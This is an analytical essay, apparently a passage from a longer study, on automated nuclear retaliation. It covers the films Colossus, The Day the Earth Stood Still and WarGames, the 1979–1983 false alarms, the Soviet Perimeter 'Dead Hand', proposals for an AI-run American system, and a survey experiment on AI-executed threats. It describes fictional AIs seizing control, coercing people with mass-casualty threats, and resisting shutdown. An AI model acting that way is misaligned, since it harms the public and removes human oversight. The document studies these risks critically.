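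A strike would be very hard to sustain, though. Colossus can destroy a city in half an hour, while the strikers would have to wait years for its weapons to fail. Each technician would also risk execution for a benefit shared by everybody. Colossus needs human labour but rarely a particular person, and it has shown that it can name a replacement. Forbin is the exception, but he never uses his own life to bargain for more than privacy. In the novel he asks Colossus to kill him, out of despair rather than as a threat, and it assures him that he will come to respect it.

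The film supports two readings of Colossus's goal, and whether the machine would really destroy its subjects depends on which is right. If it only wants to end war, killing everyone would do that permanently, and it could carry out its threat of "unburied death" without regret. If it also wants the healthy, well-fed humanity it describes in its broadcast, killing everyone would defeat its purpose, and people could reasonably suspect a bluff.

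Colossus never has to settle whether it would kill everyone, because it punishes on a smaller scale. When the film came out, the city of Los Angeles had about 2.8 million people, less than a tenth of one per cent of humanity, and the world's population was growing by that number roughly every two weeks. A machine that cared only about having enough subjects could destroy such a city and lose almost nothing. Szilard's imagined ultimatum and Kahn's machine lack this advantage, because both rest on a single threat to kill everybody. Even if people called Colossus's bluff about killing everybody, it could still carry out its smaller threats.

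### The robots that viewers were meant to trust

Nineteen years earlier, Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) had presented a similar threat as good advice. Klaatu, a visitor from space, lands in Washington with a robot called Gort, and a nervous soldier shoots Klaatu. To show his power, Klaatu stops electricity all over the world for half an hour, except in hospitals and aircraft in flight. Soldiers later kill him, but Gort revives him long enough to address a gathering of scientists.

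Klaatu explains that the planets he represents have created a police force of robots like Gort and given them absolute, irrevocable power in matters of aggression. At the first sign of violence, the robots act automatically against the aggressor. Earth may run its own affairs, but if it carries its violence into space, the robots will burn it to a cinder. Klaatu says the choice is simple, as Colossus does in its broadcast. People can "join us and live in peace, or pursue your present course and face obliteration."

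Gort is a doomsday weapon with an automatic trigger. He would kill everyone on Earth even if only one government attacked, and Klaatu does not say how the robots tell an attack from an accident. He says only that the system is imperfect but works. The film still treats Klaatu as wise, and the Hollywood Foreign Press Association gave it a special Golden Globe for promoting international understanding. The filmmakers also softened their source, Harry Bates's story "Farewell to the Master" (1940), in which the robot turns out to be the master, not the visitor who seemed to be in charge.

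Klaatu's threat in 1951 and Colossus's in 1970 differ in ways that would matter even to a viewer whose attitudes had not changed, so the contrast between the films doesn't establish that Americans stopped trusting machines with power in between. USC does connect the later film with unease about computer networks, which were then only months old, and with the automated war in Vietnam. But Klaatu is mainly practising deterrence. He asks people not to attack their neighbours and otherwise leaves them alone, whereas Colossus gives orders about where they live and whom they kill. Klaatu's people also choose to live under the robots themselves, and his demonstration with the electricity is designed not to hurt anyone, while Colossus uses bombs for its demonstration.

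Other stories do not fit a steady loss of trust either. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) was already about robots that protect people from harm so thoroughly that life is hardly worth living. Jones moved towards trust. In the sequels that Dellinger summarises, a religious sect is worshipping Colossus within five years. Forbin helps to disable it, then learns that it had been preparing to defend Earth against Martians, and his colleague gets it working again. The trilogy ends in 1977 with Colossus as humanity's guardian until people learn to guard themselves. USC's *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous guide, suggests that most people would answer the machine's prediction that humans will come to love it with Forbin's "Never!", but Jones seems to have been less sure of that answer.

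So the comparison is weak evidence about public attitudes, but it does show that the two films place the danger differently. In the 1951 film, people are too violent to trust with their own weapons, and a machine from a better society restrains them. In the 1970 film, the governments that built the weapons also build the machine, and it learns its methods from them.

### A film that few people saw

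Universal opened the film in May 1970 at one New York cinema, with no publicity, and it took $7,473 in its first week. The studio withdrew it, changed the title from *The Forbin Project* to *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, and tried again in Los Angeles in August. A release on 37 New York screens in October brought in about $150,000. By then the film, made on a budget of $2 million, had taken $308,828 in all at the cinemas that the trade paper Variety tracked, while *Dr. Strangelove* had earned nearly thirty times that amount.

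Many people probably didn't know the film existed, so its failure does not show that they were unafraid of computers. Moria Reviews' *Colossus* blames poor distribution, and TCM's *Colossus* points to the lack of major stars. Reviewers were mostly kinder than the public. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* thought it was not as good as *Dr. Strangelove* but found it funny and intelligent, and it was nominated for a Hugo, one of science fiction's main awards. Tom Milne of Time Out, whose verdict appears on Rotten Tomatoes' *Colossus*, praised the beginning but called the script craven for losing its nerve.

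The film's reputation grew later. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, and TCM says it has gained a cult following as technology has advanced. Later viewers may well have seen their own worries in the film, but it cannot have done much to spread those worries in 1970. Universal eventually planned a remake starring Will Smith and hired a succession of writers, but the project reportedly collapsed.

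## WarGames: the computer that mistakes a game for a war

The computer in John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from a real war. It makes no threats, unlike Colossus, which understands what its missiles will do when it threatens to fire them.

### Why the officers lose their keys

The film opens in an underground launch centre, where two Air Force officers receive an order to fire. Both must turn their keys to launch the missile. The senior officer wants to speak to someone on the phone before he kills twenty million people, and his junior draws a pistol on him. The order turns out to be a drill, in which 22% of the crews fail to launch.

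John McKittrick is a civilian engineer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles from inside a mountain in Colorado. He persuades the government to replace the missile launch crews with electronics. The President will still decide whether to launch, but the order will be carried out by WOPR, a computer that simulates possible world wars day and night.

McKittrick's case for removing the crews resembles Strangelove's case for an automatic bomb, but the drill result hardly weakens the American threat. The United States then had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. If 22% failed to launch, 780 would still do so, in addition to the weapons on submarines and bombers. To launch the other 220, the government removes the last people who might notice that an order made no sense.

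The real Pentagon had reasons to worry about its crews. *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) reports that it took about 5,000 people a year off nuclear duties in the mid-1970s, out of some 115,000, most often for drug abuse. But General James Hartinger of NORAD wanted to keep people involved, as screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. Hartinger complained to Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, that the Defense Department kept trying to get humans out of the loop to save time. He said that there had been false alarms and that he slept well because he was in charge. The film's General Beringer, whom Hartinger inspired, says much the same about the men in the silos.

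### A game that nobody stops

David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy, wants to play a company's new computer games before they go on sale. He has his computer dial every number in a California town and note the ones that a computer answers. Lasker and Parkes based David largely on a young hacker, David Scott Lewis, who had used the same method. They also asked the computer scientist Willis Ware whether an outsider could reach NORAD's computers. Ware said it was possible because staff sometimes left a line open to work from home.

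One of the systems David finds has a list of games. He learns that its designer, Stephen Falken, had a son called Joshua who died, and guesses that the boy's name is the password. He chooses Global Thermonuclear War, takes the Soviet side and aims missiles at Las Vegas and Seattle. WOPR shows the missiles on NORAD's screens, and the officers think the attack is real until they trace the signals to a simulation. By then David has switched off his computer.

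WOPR keeps playing the American side because its goal is to win and David left without finishing the game. When he asks whether it is playing a game or the attack is real, it asks him what the difference is. There is no difference for WOPR, because McKittrick has put the same program in charge of both the simulations and the missiles.

WOPR then shows NORAD an enormous Soviet strike. David has brought Falken out of retirement, and Falken asks Beringer whether an unprovoked all-out attack makes sense. Beringer holds his fire while his staff telephone the bases that should be hit first. The men there are still on the phone after the screens show their bases destroyed.

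Since the humans will not launch, WOPR tries to do it alone. It lacks the launch code, so it starts guessing. The code has ten letters and digits, which gives

36^10 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15

possible codes. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about 116 years. WOPR needs only minutes because the film lets it confirm one character at a time, which cuts the number of guesses to 10 × 36 = 360 at most. A real lock should never reveal which characters are right, but then the film would have no countdown.

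Beringer wants to shut the machine down, but McKittrick says the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch their missiles. As in *Dr. Strangelove*, a precaution against the enemy stops the owners from switching off their own machine.

### Noughts and crosses

David gets WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up the search for the code. It announces that "the only winning move is not to play".

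The first half of this lesson is correct. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. Only 46,080 of them, about 18%, end in a draw, and in the rest the loser made a mistake. A player who examines every possibility can always avoid losing, so two such players always draw. A program could therefore learn from playing itself that it cannot force a win. If its only goal were to win, that would give it a reason to stop, even if it did not fear death or care whether Las Vegas was destroyed.

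The comparison with nuclear war is weaker. Noughts and crosses is a zero-sum game. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero. Two countries that destroy each other might both score −100, while two that leave each other alone both score 0. This gives WOPR a much stronger reason not to play than noughts and crosses does, but neither country can secure peace by itself, because the other might still attack. A country that promised never to launch, even after an attack, would also give up its deterrent.

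WOPR's finding that nobody wins also depends on what people programmed into it. The rules of noughts and crosses define a win, but the programmers of a simulated war have to decide how many missiles get through, how many people the fallout kills and how many survivors count as a victory. Planners who thought their country could win would have chosen different numbers, and WOPR might then have found a winning move.

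### The real false alarms

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, three years to the day after one of several false alarms at NORAD, as Rogoway points out in *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the familiar explanation that a technician had put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this, reporting that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack and that the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

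Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, though the President was not aboard. Staff checked the satellites and radars, and neither showed any missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists put the length of the alarm at six minutes. This is the real case closest to the film, because the screens showed a simulation as if it were a real war. In response, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

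A faulty 46-cent chip set off the false alarms of June 1980. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed 200. The duty controller there ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, adds that a display later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

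Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how officers recognized the alarm as false within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the missile counts followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. But NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of what it was sending out. Three days later, it ran the same equipment to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

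The senators concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* is less reassuring. The alert on 3 June lasted 33 minutes, although NORAD reported early that its sensors had detected nothing. The officers kept following their checklists, which did not cover what to do when nobody trusted the display. Both judgements seem fair, since people prevented anything irreversible but continued the procedure long after they had stopped believing the warning.

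Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone one night that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about to wake Carter when he got another call saying it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts it on 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because that alarm came in the middle of the night in Washington and its false numbers contained many twos.

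The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, almost four months after the film opened. Satellites falsely detected five American missiles because sunlight on high clouds resembled the flames of rockets. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not detected any. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits him alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. This probably overstates his role, because his job was to report what the satellites detected, and his superiors would have decided whether to launch.

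### Why it was reasonable to doubt the screens

A rough calculation shows why all these officers were right to hesitate. NORAD told the senators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, say 2.5 times. Suppose also, to invent a number, that the chance of a real surprise attack is 1% a year. The chance that any one warning is real is then about

0.01 / (0.01 + 2.5) ≈ 0.4%

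If a second set of sensors, which would miss a real attack only one time in a hundred, shows nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 0.004%.

In a crisis the first figure is much higher. If the officers believe there is a 10% chance of an attack in the coming week, they should compare that with the 0.048 false warnings they can expect in a week. The chance that a warning is real becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.048), or about 68%. If the second set of sensors shows nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. So the officers' good sense matters less than whether they have a separate source to check. A false alarm is also much safer in a calm year like 1979 than in a tense one. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

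A second source can confirm a warning of attack only if it is independent of the first. In the film, WOPR supplies all the screens at NORAD, so two matching screens don't confirm an attack, and General Beringer has to learn by telephone that the attack isn't real.

The film dramatised a danger that Americans could already have read about, because newspapers had reported the American false alarms. Hartinger had also mentioned false alarms to the screenwriters. The film earned about $80 million in the United States, so the subject did not deter audiences, though many people may have come for the teenager and his computer. Petrov's alarm cannot have influenced the film or its first audiences, because the Soviet authorities kept it secret for years.

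### Reagan's question

Lasker had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since he was a boy, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. He asked Mrs Reagan to show the film at Camp David, and the President watched it there on Saturday 4 June 1983. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that the film left everyone quiet until Mrs Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

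The main source for what happened next is *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. On 8 June, Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and congressmen and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Weinberg confirms that Reagan mentioned the film to congressmen, but Kaplan seems to be the only source for Vessey's answer.

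Reagan's question about "something like this" seems to have been about hacking. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston retells Kaplan's story and has Reagan ask whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. Kaplan says Vessey's staff passed the same question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreakers. Latham's alarming answer was about break-ins like David's telephone call, and nobody seems to have asked him whether a computer might launch missiles.

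The same is true of the policy that followed. Kaplan traces a series of memos and studies from Reagan's question to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), warns that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could intercept messages or get into computers. It sets up a steering group and makes the director of the NSA responsible for protecting sensitive government systems. The released text does not mention missiles or false warnings. It omits at least one paragraph, but that paragraph is unlikely to be about missiles, because an undated White House draft has a paragraph at the same point about foreigners buying property that could threaten American communications.

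Lewis, the hacker who inspired David's character, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, the government took weapons systems offline and put more humans in the loop. The directive does not support this claim. NORAD made its main changes after the false alarms in 1980 and 1981, before the film was made. One change required Strategic Air Command's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data before alerting the bombers.

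Weinberg thinks the film reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. But he denies that films shaped Reagan's policy, because Reagan had formed his views long before and watched films for enjoyment. Journalists have since told a similar story about President Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film.

### What officials were already planning

NSDD-145 replaced President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. An early draft of NSDD-145 survives as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a CIA cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's directive, and the group first met on 29 August. That was less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question, so the dates fit Kaplan's account, but the note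 describes a revision of existing policy and does not mention the film or the question.

It does say that the draft significantly changed the policy's scope by adding computers. This is where the film is most likely to have mattered, but officials had other reasons to add them. The directive notes that telecommunications and computers were merging. Ware had been warning the Pentagon about break-ins for years, and Latham could answer Vessey quickly. That summer the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had got into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In October, GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) told Congress that the government needed a comprehensive policy.

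So the film probably drew the President's attention to a problem specialists already knew about, and it may have made the new policy come sooner. To show that it did more, historians would need a document linking Reagan's question to the August meeting, or evidence that before June nobody had planned to revise Carter's directive.

The bodies the directive created were issuing rules by October 1986, when the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) appeared. MEL Magazine therefore seems to be wrong in reporting that privacy concerns kept the directive's committee from being formed. But the directive did not last long in its original form. Congressman Jack Brooks, who had also asked the auditors to investigate NORAD's false alarms, did not want an intelligence agency overseeing civilian computers. Congress took that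 power away from the NSA in the Computer Security Act of 1987.

### The film in Congress

The film's influence is clearer in the law on computer crime. Bankston says committees watched clips from it at hearings on hacking. Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking in 1984, as part of a large crime bill. A House committee's report on those provisions called the film's portrayal of automatic dialling and access realistic. Congress expanded the provisions in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law on hacking.

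Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, six years before the film, but it did not pass. By 1983 home computers were spreading and the Milwaukee case was in the news, so Congress might well have acted without *WarGames*. The clips helped members who had never used a modem see what one could do.

Both the directive and the new laws dealt with people like David, who get into computers without permission. McKittrick had official approval when he gave WOPR control of the missiles, so neither would have stopped him.

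## Perimeter: a real system, and an experiment on automatic threats

When *WarGames* opened in 1983, Soviet engineers were already building Perimeter, a system to fire their country's nuclear missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. The system's commanders nicknamed it the Dead Hand.

Perimeter has no bombs of its own and passes an order to an ordinary arsenal, so it is not a doomsday device in Kahn's sense, though its effect might have been close to that of one. According to Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, the weapons it could launch had up to 50,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, or about 600 megatons by his figures. The fifty bombs in *Dr. Strangelove* total roughly 5,000 megatons.

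### Why Soviet leaders wanted it

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was stationing new SS-20 missiles, and NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand, told Daily Kos (2009) that in these years Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation.

Much of the evidence comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which collects interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officials around the end of the Cold War. One of them, Varfolomei Korobushin, was a general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He said that satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but the Soviets would not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles,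 about 14 minutes before the first one hit. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, less than three minutes would remain after the 13 seconds needed to send the order to the launch sites and the minute needed to get the missiles ready.

Korobushin thought that was enough, but missiles fired from nearby submarines or western Europe would leave even less time. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official who took part in the same interview, said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

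Korobushin also believed the Americans had something similar. He described flying command posts that used the president's recorded voice to launch missiles, and said that in 1977 the Soviets developed "a similar but better system". In *Dr. Strangelove*, too, the Soviets build their machine partly because they think the Americans are working on one.

### From the switch to the rockets

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* article published in October 1993. He interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed some of the main details. The article and later accounts suggest the following sequence.

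1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, switches the system on by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from firing.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, list sensors for radiation, shaking ground and air pressure, and Korobushin also mentions light.
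3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership. If it can, the leaders keep the decision.
4. If the line is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too. It transfers the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. A buried antenna sends the launch order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These carry radio transmitters, and during a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast the order and the codes to the missile fields below. The missiles then launch without any help from their own crews.

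The command rockets had to survive the first strike. Korobushin said their silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary missile silos could.

The third step, checking whether the leadership is still in contact, would have saved the world in *Dr. Strangelove*. When the last bomber drops its bomb, the Soviet Premier is alive and has been talking to the American President on the telephone. Perimeter would have detected the explosion but left the decision to him.

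When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system by accident, he replied that it was switched off and that the Soviets would turn it on only in a crisis. Keeping it off is a strong safeguard in ordinary years, but in a crisis only the other checks remain, and they are not fully independent. For example, a Soviet warhead that exploded by accident near Moscow might both set off the sensors and cut the telephone lines. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

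### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired about 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual. Blair later learned that they were part of a test of Perimeter. The general staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

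The test showed that one missile could send a launch order to another far away, but it could not show how the sensors would behave in a real attack on Moscow. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system came into service in 1985.

### What the officers in the bunker do

The accounts disagree about whether a person has to approve the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz say the officers in the bunker receive authority to launch, which implies they can refuse. In Blair's version, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. Korobushin said there was no need for anyone to push a button.

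In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out that the interviews contradict one another. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing it. Several others said that the Soviets had deployed it but would activate it only in a crisis.

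Korobushin was in a good position to know, but the record of his interview is a summary written from notes and may not preserve his exact meaning. The interviewers usually tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing each other. Korobushin's interview, however, took place in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so their shared account of an automatic trigger is weaker evidence than two independent statements would be. The witnesses may also have had different versions in mind, since Burr and Savranskaya distinguish command rockets launched by people from those launched by sensors. The evidence that the command rockets existed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they could launch without a human decision.

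A crew that could choose whether to launch would have had a great deal of power. If a single crew controlled Perimeter and failed to launch as often as the crews in *WarGames*, there would be a 22% chance that Perimeter launched nothing. Planners who feared that outcome had a reason to remove the crew's choice, even though a crew that could refuse might prevent a launch after a false alarm.

### Why keep it secret?

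A secret deterrent cannot deter an enemy, as Strangelove complains to the Soviet ambassador. Korobushin's interview in December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union had collapsed, contains a real example. He said that Presidential Directive 59, an American policy that suggested striking Soviet leaders early in a war, "would have been futile" because of the Dead Hand. The Americans who wrote the policy had no way of knowing this.

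The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired*, on why the Soviets kept the system secret. Thompson said that they were secretive in general and that they worried the Americans would find a way to disable it. The third reason, which he found the most interesting, was that they had also built it to deter themselves.

He heard this from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, and from another Russian source, Zheleznyakov. In an extract on WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov says the purpose was to calm the "hotheads" who might want to launch too early. Thompson (2009) gives the example of a radar signal that might be missiles or geese. Leaders who waited to find out might lose their chance to hit back, but if they had Perimeter, they could switch it on and wait, because a nuclear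 explosion at home is much easier to confirm than a launch on the other side of the world.

A simple model shows when this argument works. Let

- r be the chance that a warning is real;
- s be the chance that the country could still retaliate if its leaders waited;
- V be the value that the leaders place on retaliating after a real attack; and
- L be the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

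Launching at once helps the leaders only if the attack is real and waiting would have cost them their chance to retaliate. So they launch at once if

r(1 − s)V > (1 − r)L

Suppose V and L are both 100 and r is 68%, roughly what officers might believe in a very tense week before checking a second set of sensors. If s is only 20%, the left side is 54.4 and the right side is 32, so the leaders launch. If Perimeter raises s to 90%, the left side falls to 6.8 and they wait.

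The result depends heavily on V, the value leaders place on revenge. Leaders who saw no point in revenge (V = 0) would never launch on a warning, with or without Perimeter, while those with a V above about 470 would launch even with it. Perimeter would keep only leaders in between from launching on a warning, and only if they trusted the system.

This kind of restraint works even if the enemy knows nothing about the system, which would explain the secrecy. A secret dead hand could therefore reduce the risk of war if it prevented more mistaken launches than it caused. But leaders who felt sure of retaliating might take more risks in a crisis.

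The evidence that the Soviets built Perimeter to make a hasty launch unnecessary is thin. It comes from interviews given decades later, and people who worked on such a system have a reason to describe it as a safety device. Korobushin, however, said his main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an American launch, and that Soviet planners based their calculations on firing before the American missiles landed. A country may prepare to launch quickly and still want an alternative. But even if Perimeter was meant to provide one, Soviet planners kept spending heavily on the ability to launch quickly.

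### "Dr. Strangelove was real?"

Journalists explained Perimeter through Kubrick's film from the start. A week after Blair's article, an American news item reposted as *life imitates cold war art* said the "cold-war satire wasn't so far off". It also said that some outside analysts were doubtful and that the CIA and the Pentagon would not comment. The Independent reported that specialists thought Blair's claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

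Writers made the comparison with *Dr. Strangelove* again when Thompson's article appeared in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took its headline, *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from Strangelove's complaint about secrecy. The science fiction site io9 began *Russia's Doomsday Machine* by asking whether readers remembered the one in the film. When the Daily Kos interviewer described Hoffman's book to their mother, she gasped and asked, "Dr. Strangelove was real?"

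Smith calls Perimeter and the film's doomsday machine strikingly similar, and quotes Strangelove on a network of sensors that measure heat, ground shock, air pressure and radioactivity. But those lines are not in the finished film, where Strangelove mentions only computers and a tape. They probably come from an earlier script or the novelization. Unlike Perimeter, the film's machine is always on, fires after a single explosion, and gives nobody a chance to refuse. A reader who learned about Perimeter only through this comparison would probably think it was more dangerous in peacetime than it was.

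The film may also have made the real system harder to believe in. A Slate essayist wrote that he would have dismissed questions about doomsday devices as "apocalyptic film fantasy" before he read a review of Smith's book *Doomsday Men*, about fourteen years after Blair's article.

All this shows that *Dr. Strangelove* gave writers a quick way to explain an obscure weapon, but not that the public was afraid. In the extract on Infowarrior's *Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson complains that few people seemed to notice when word of Perimeter got out, and that former senior American officials said they had never heard of it. When he told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about it, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. If Americans had strongly feared doomsday machines since 1964,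 the discovery of something like a real one might have caused more alarm. But the Cold War was over by 1993, and many people may have thought the danger had passed.

Thompson reported that the system was still armed, though on lower alert. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian weapons, told him it was now "just another cog in the machine". Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

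### Calls for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American version in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They worried, much as Soviet leaders had, that an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before anyone could give an order, because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave a president less time to respond. They argued that the United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). They later repeated the call in a second article, arguing that America needed a dead hand more than ever.

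Most of the replies were hostile. Luke O'Brien answered in the same magazine that September, under a title that began "Whither Skynet?" Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, said his immediate answer was no.

The case against the proposal rests partly on the false alarms of the Cold War. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that Petrov recognised a false alarm because he understood the context, which AI systems often fail to do. They also argued that keeping a human involved is not enough, because the human may trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz added that engineers have almost no data on real nuclear wars to train such a system, and that an enemy might hack it.

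Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, considered machine learning too immature for nuclear operations. They distinguished it from older systems, which follow rules written by people and can be reliable in predictable settings but often fail in new ones. Perimeter, as Blair and Thompson describe it, is one of these older systems. Its few simple checks are at least easy to inspect, while a system that learned the signs of an attack from data could make mistakes its builders did not foresee.

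Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate. The United States has missile submarines at sea that an enemy would struggle to find, so its weapons are fairly safe. But someone still has to order the submarines to fire, and this is the strongest part of Lowther and McGiffin's argument. A computer is one solution, and delegating authority to more people is another. Blair reported that the United States had long given some military commanders the authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the country's leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegation makes it more likely that someone can still give the order, but it requires trusting each commander. General Ripper exploits a similar arrangement in *Dr. Strangelove*.

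### Medvedev's reminder

By 2025, some Russian officials no longer avoided the subject. On 31 July, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev, who was trading insults with President Trump over sanctions and the war in Ukraine, told him to remember his favourite films about the "walking dead" and how dangerous the supposedly nonexistent "Dead Hand" could be. The next day, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case the remarks were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered.

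Medvedev's reminder about the Dead Hand had little deterrent value. The system is meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia, but Trump was threatening sanctions. Medvedev was deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, but he did not command its missiles. He also did not name an act that would trigger the system, so nobody could tell what to avoid. Trump did not back down in public, though one exchange is little evidence of what a serious threat would do.

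### A computer threatens Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a much more specific threat. They tested whether a nuclear threat becomes more credible when a computer will carry it out, as Strangelove claims in a speech they quote. No government is known to have tried such a threat in a real crisis, so they used survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different texts.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, and Russia under Vladimir Putin has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. The researchers chose Russia partly because it had built Perimeter and, unlike Britain and the United States, had not pledged to keep humans in control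 of nuclear weapons.

In one version, Putin will decide whether to fire. In the other, an AI system will fire automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the second version, that the computer is switched on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and the chance that it would fire one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said whether Britain should join in defying the threat. The table shows how the answers differed when a computer was in charge.

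| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
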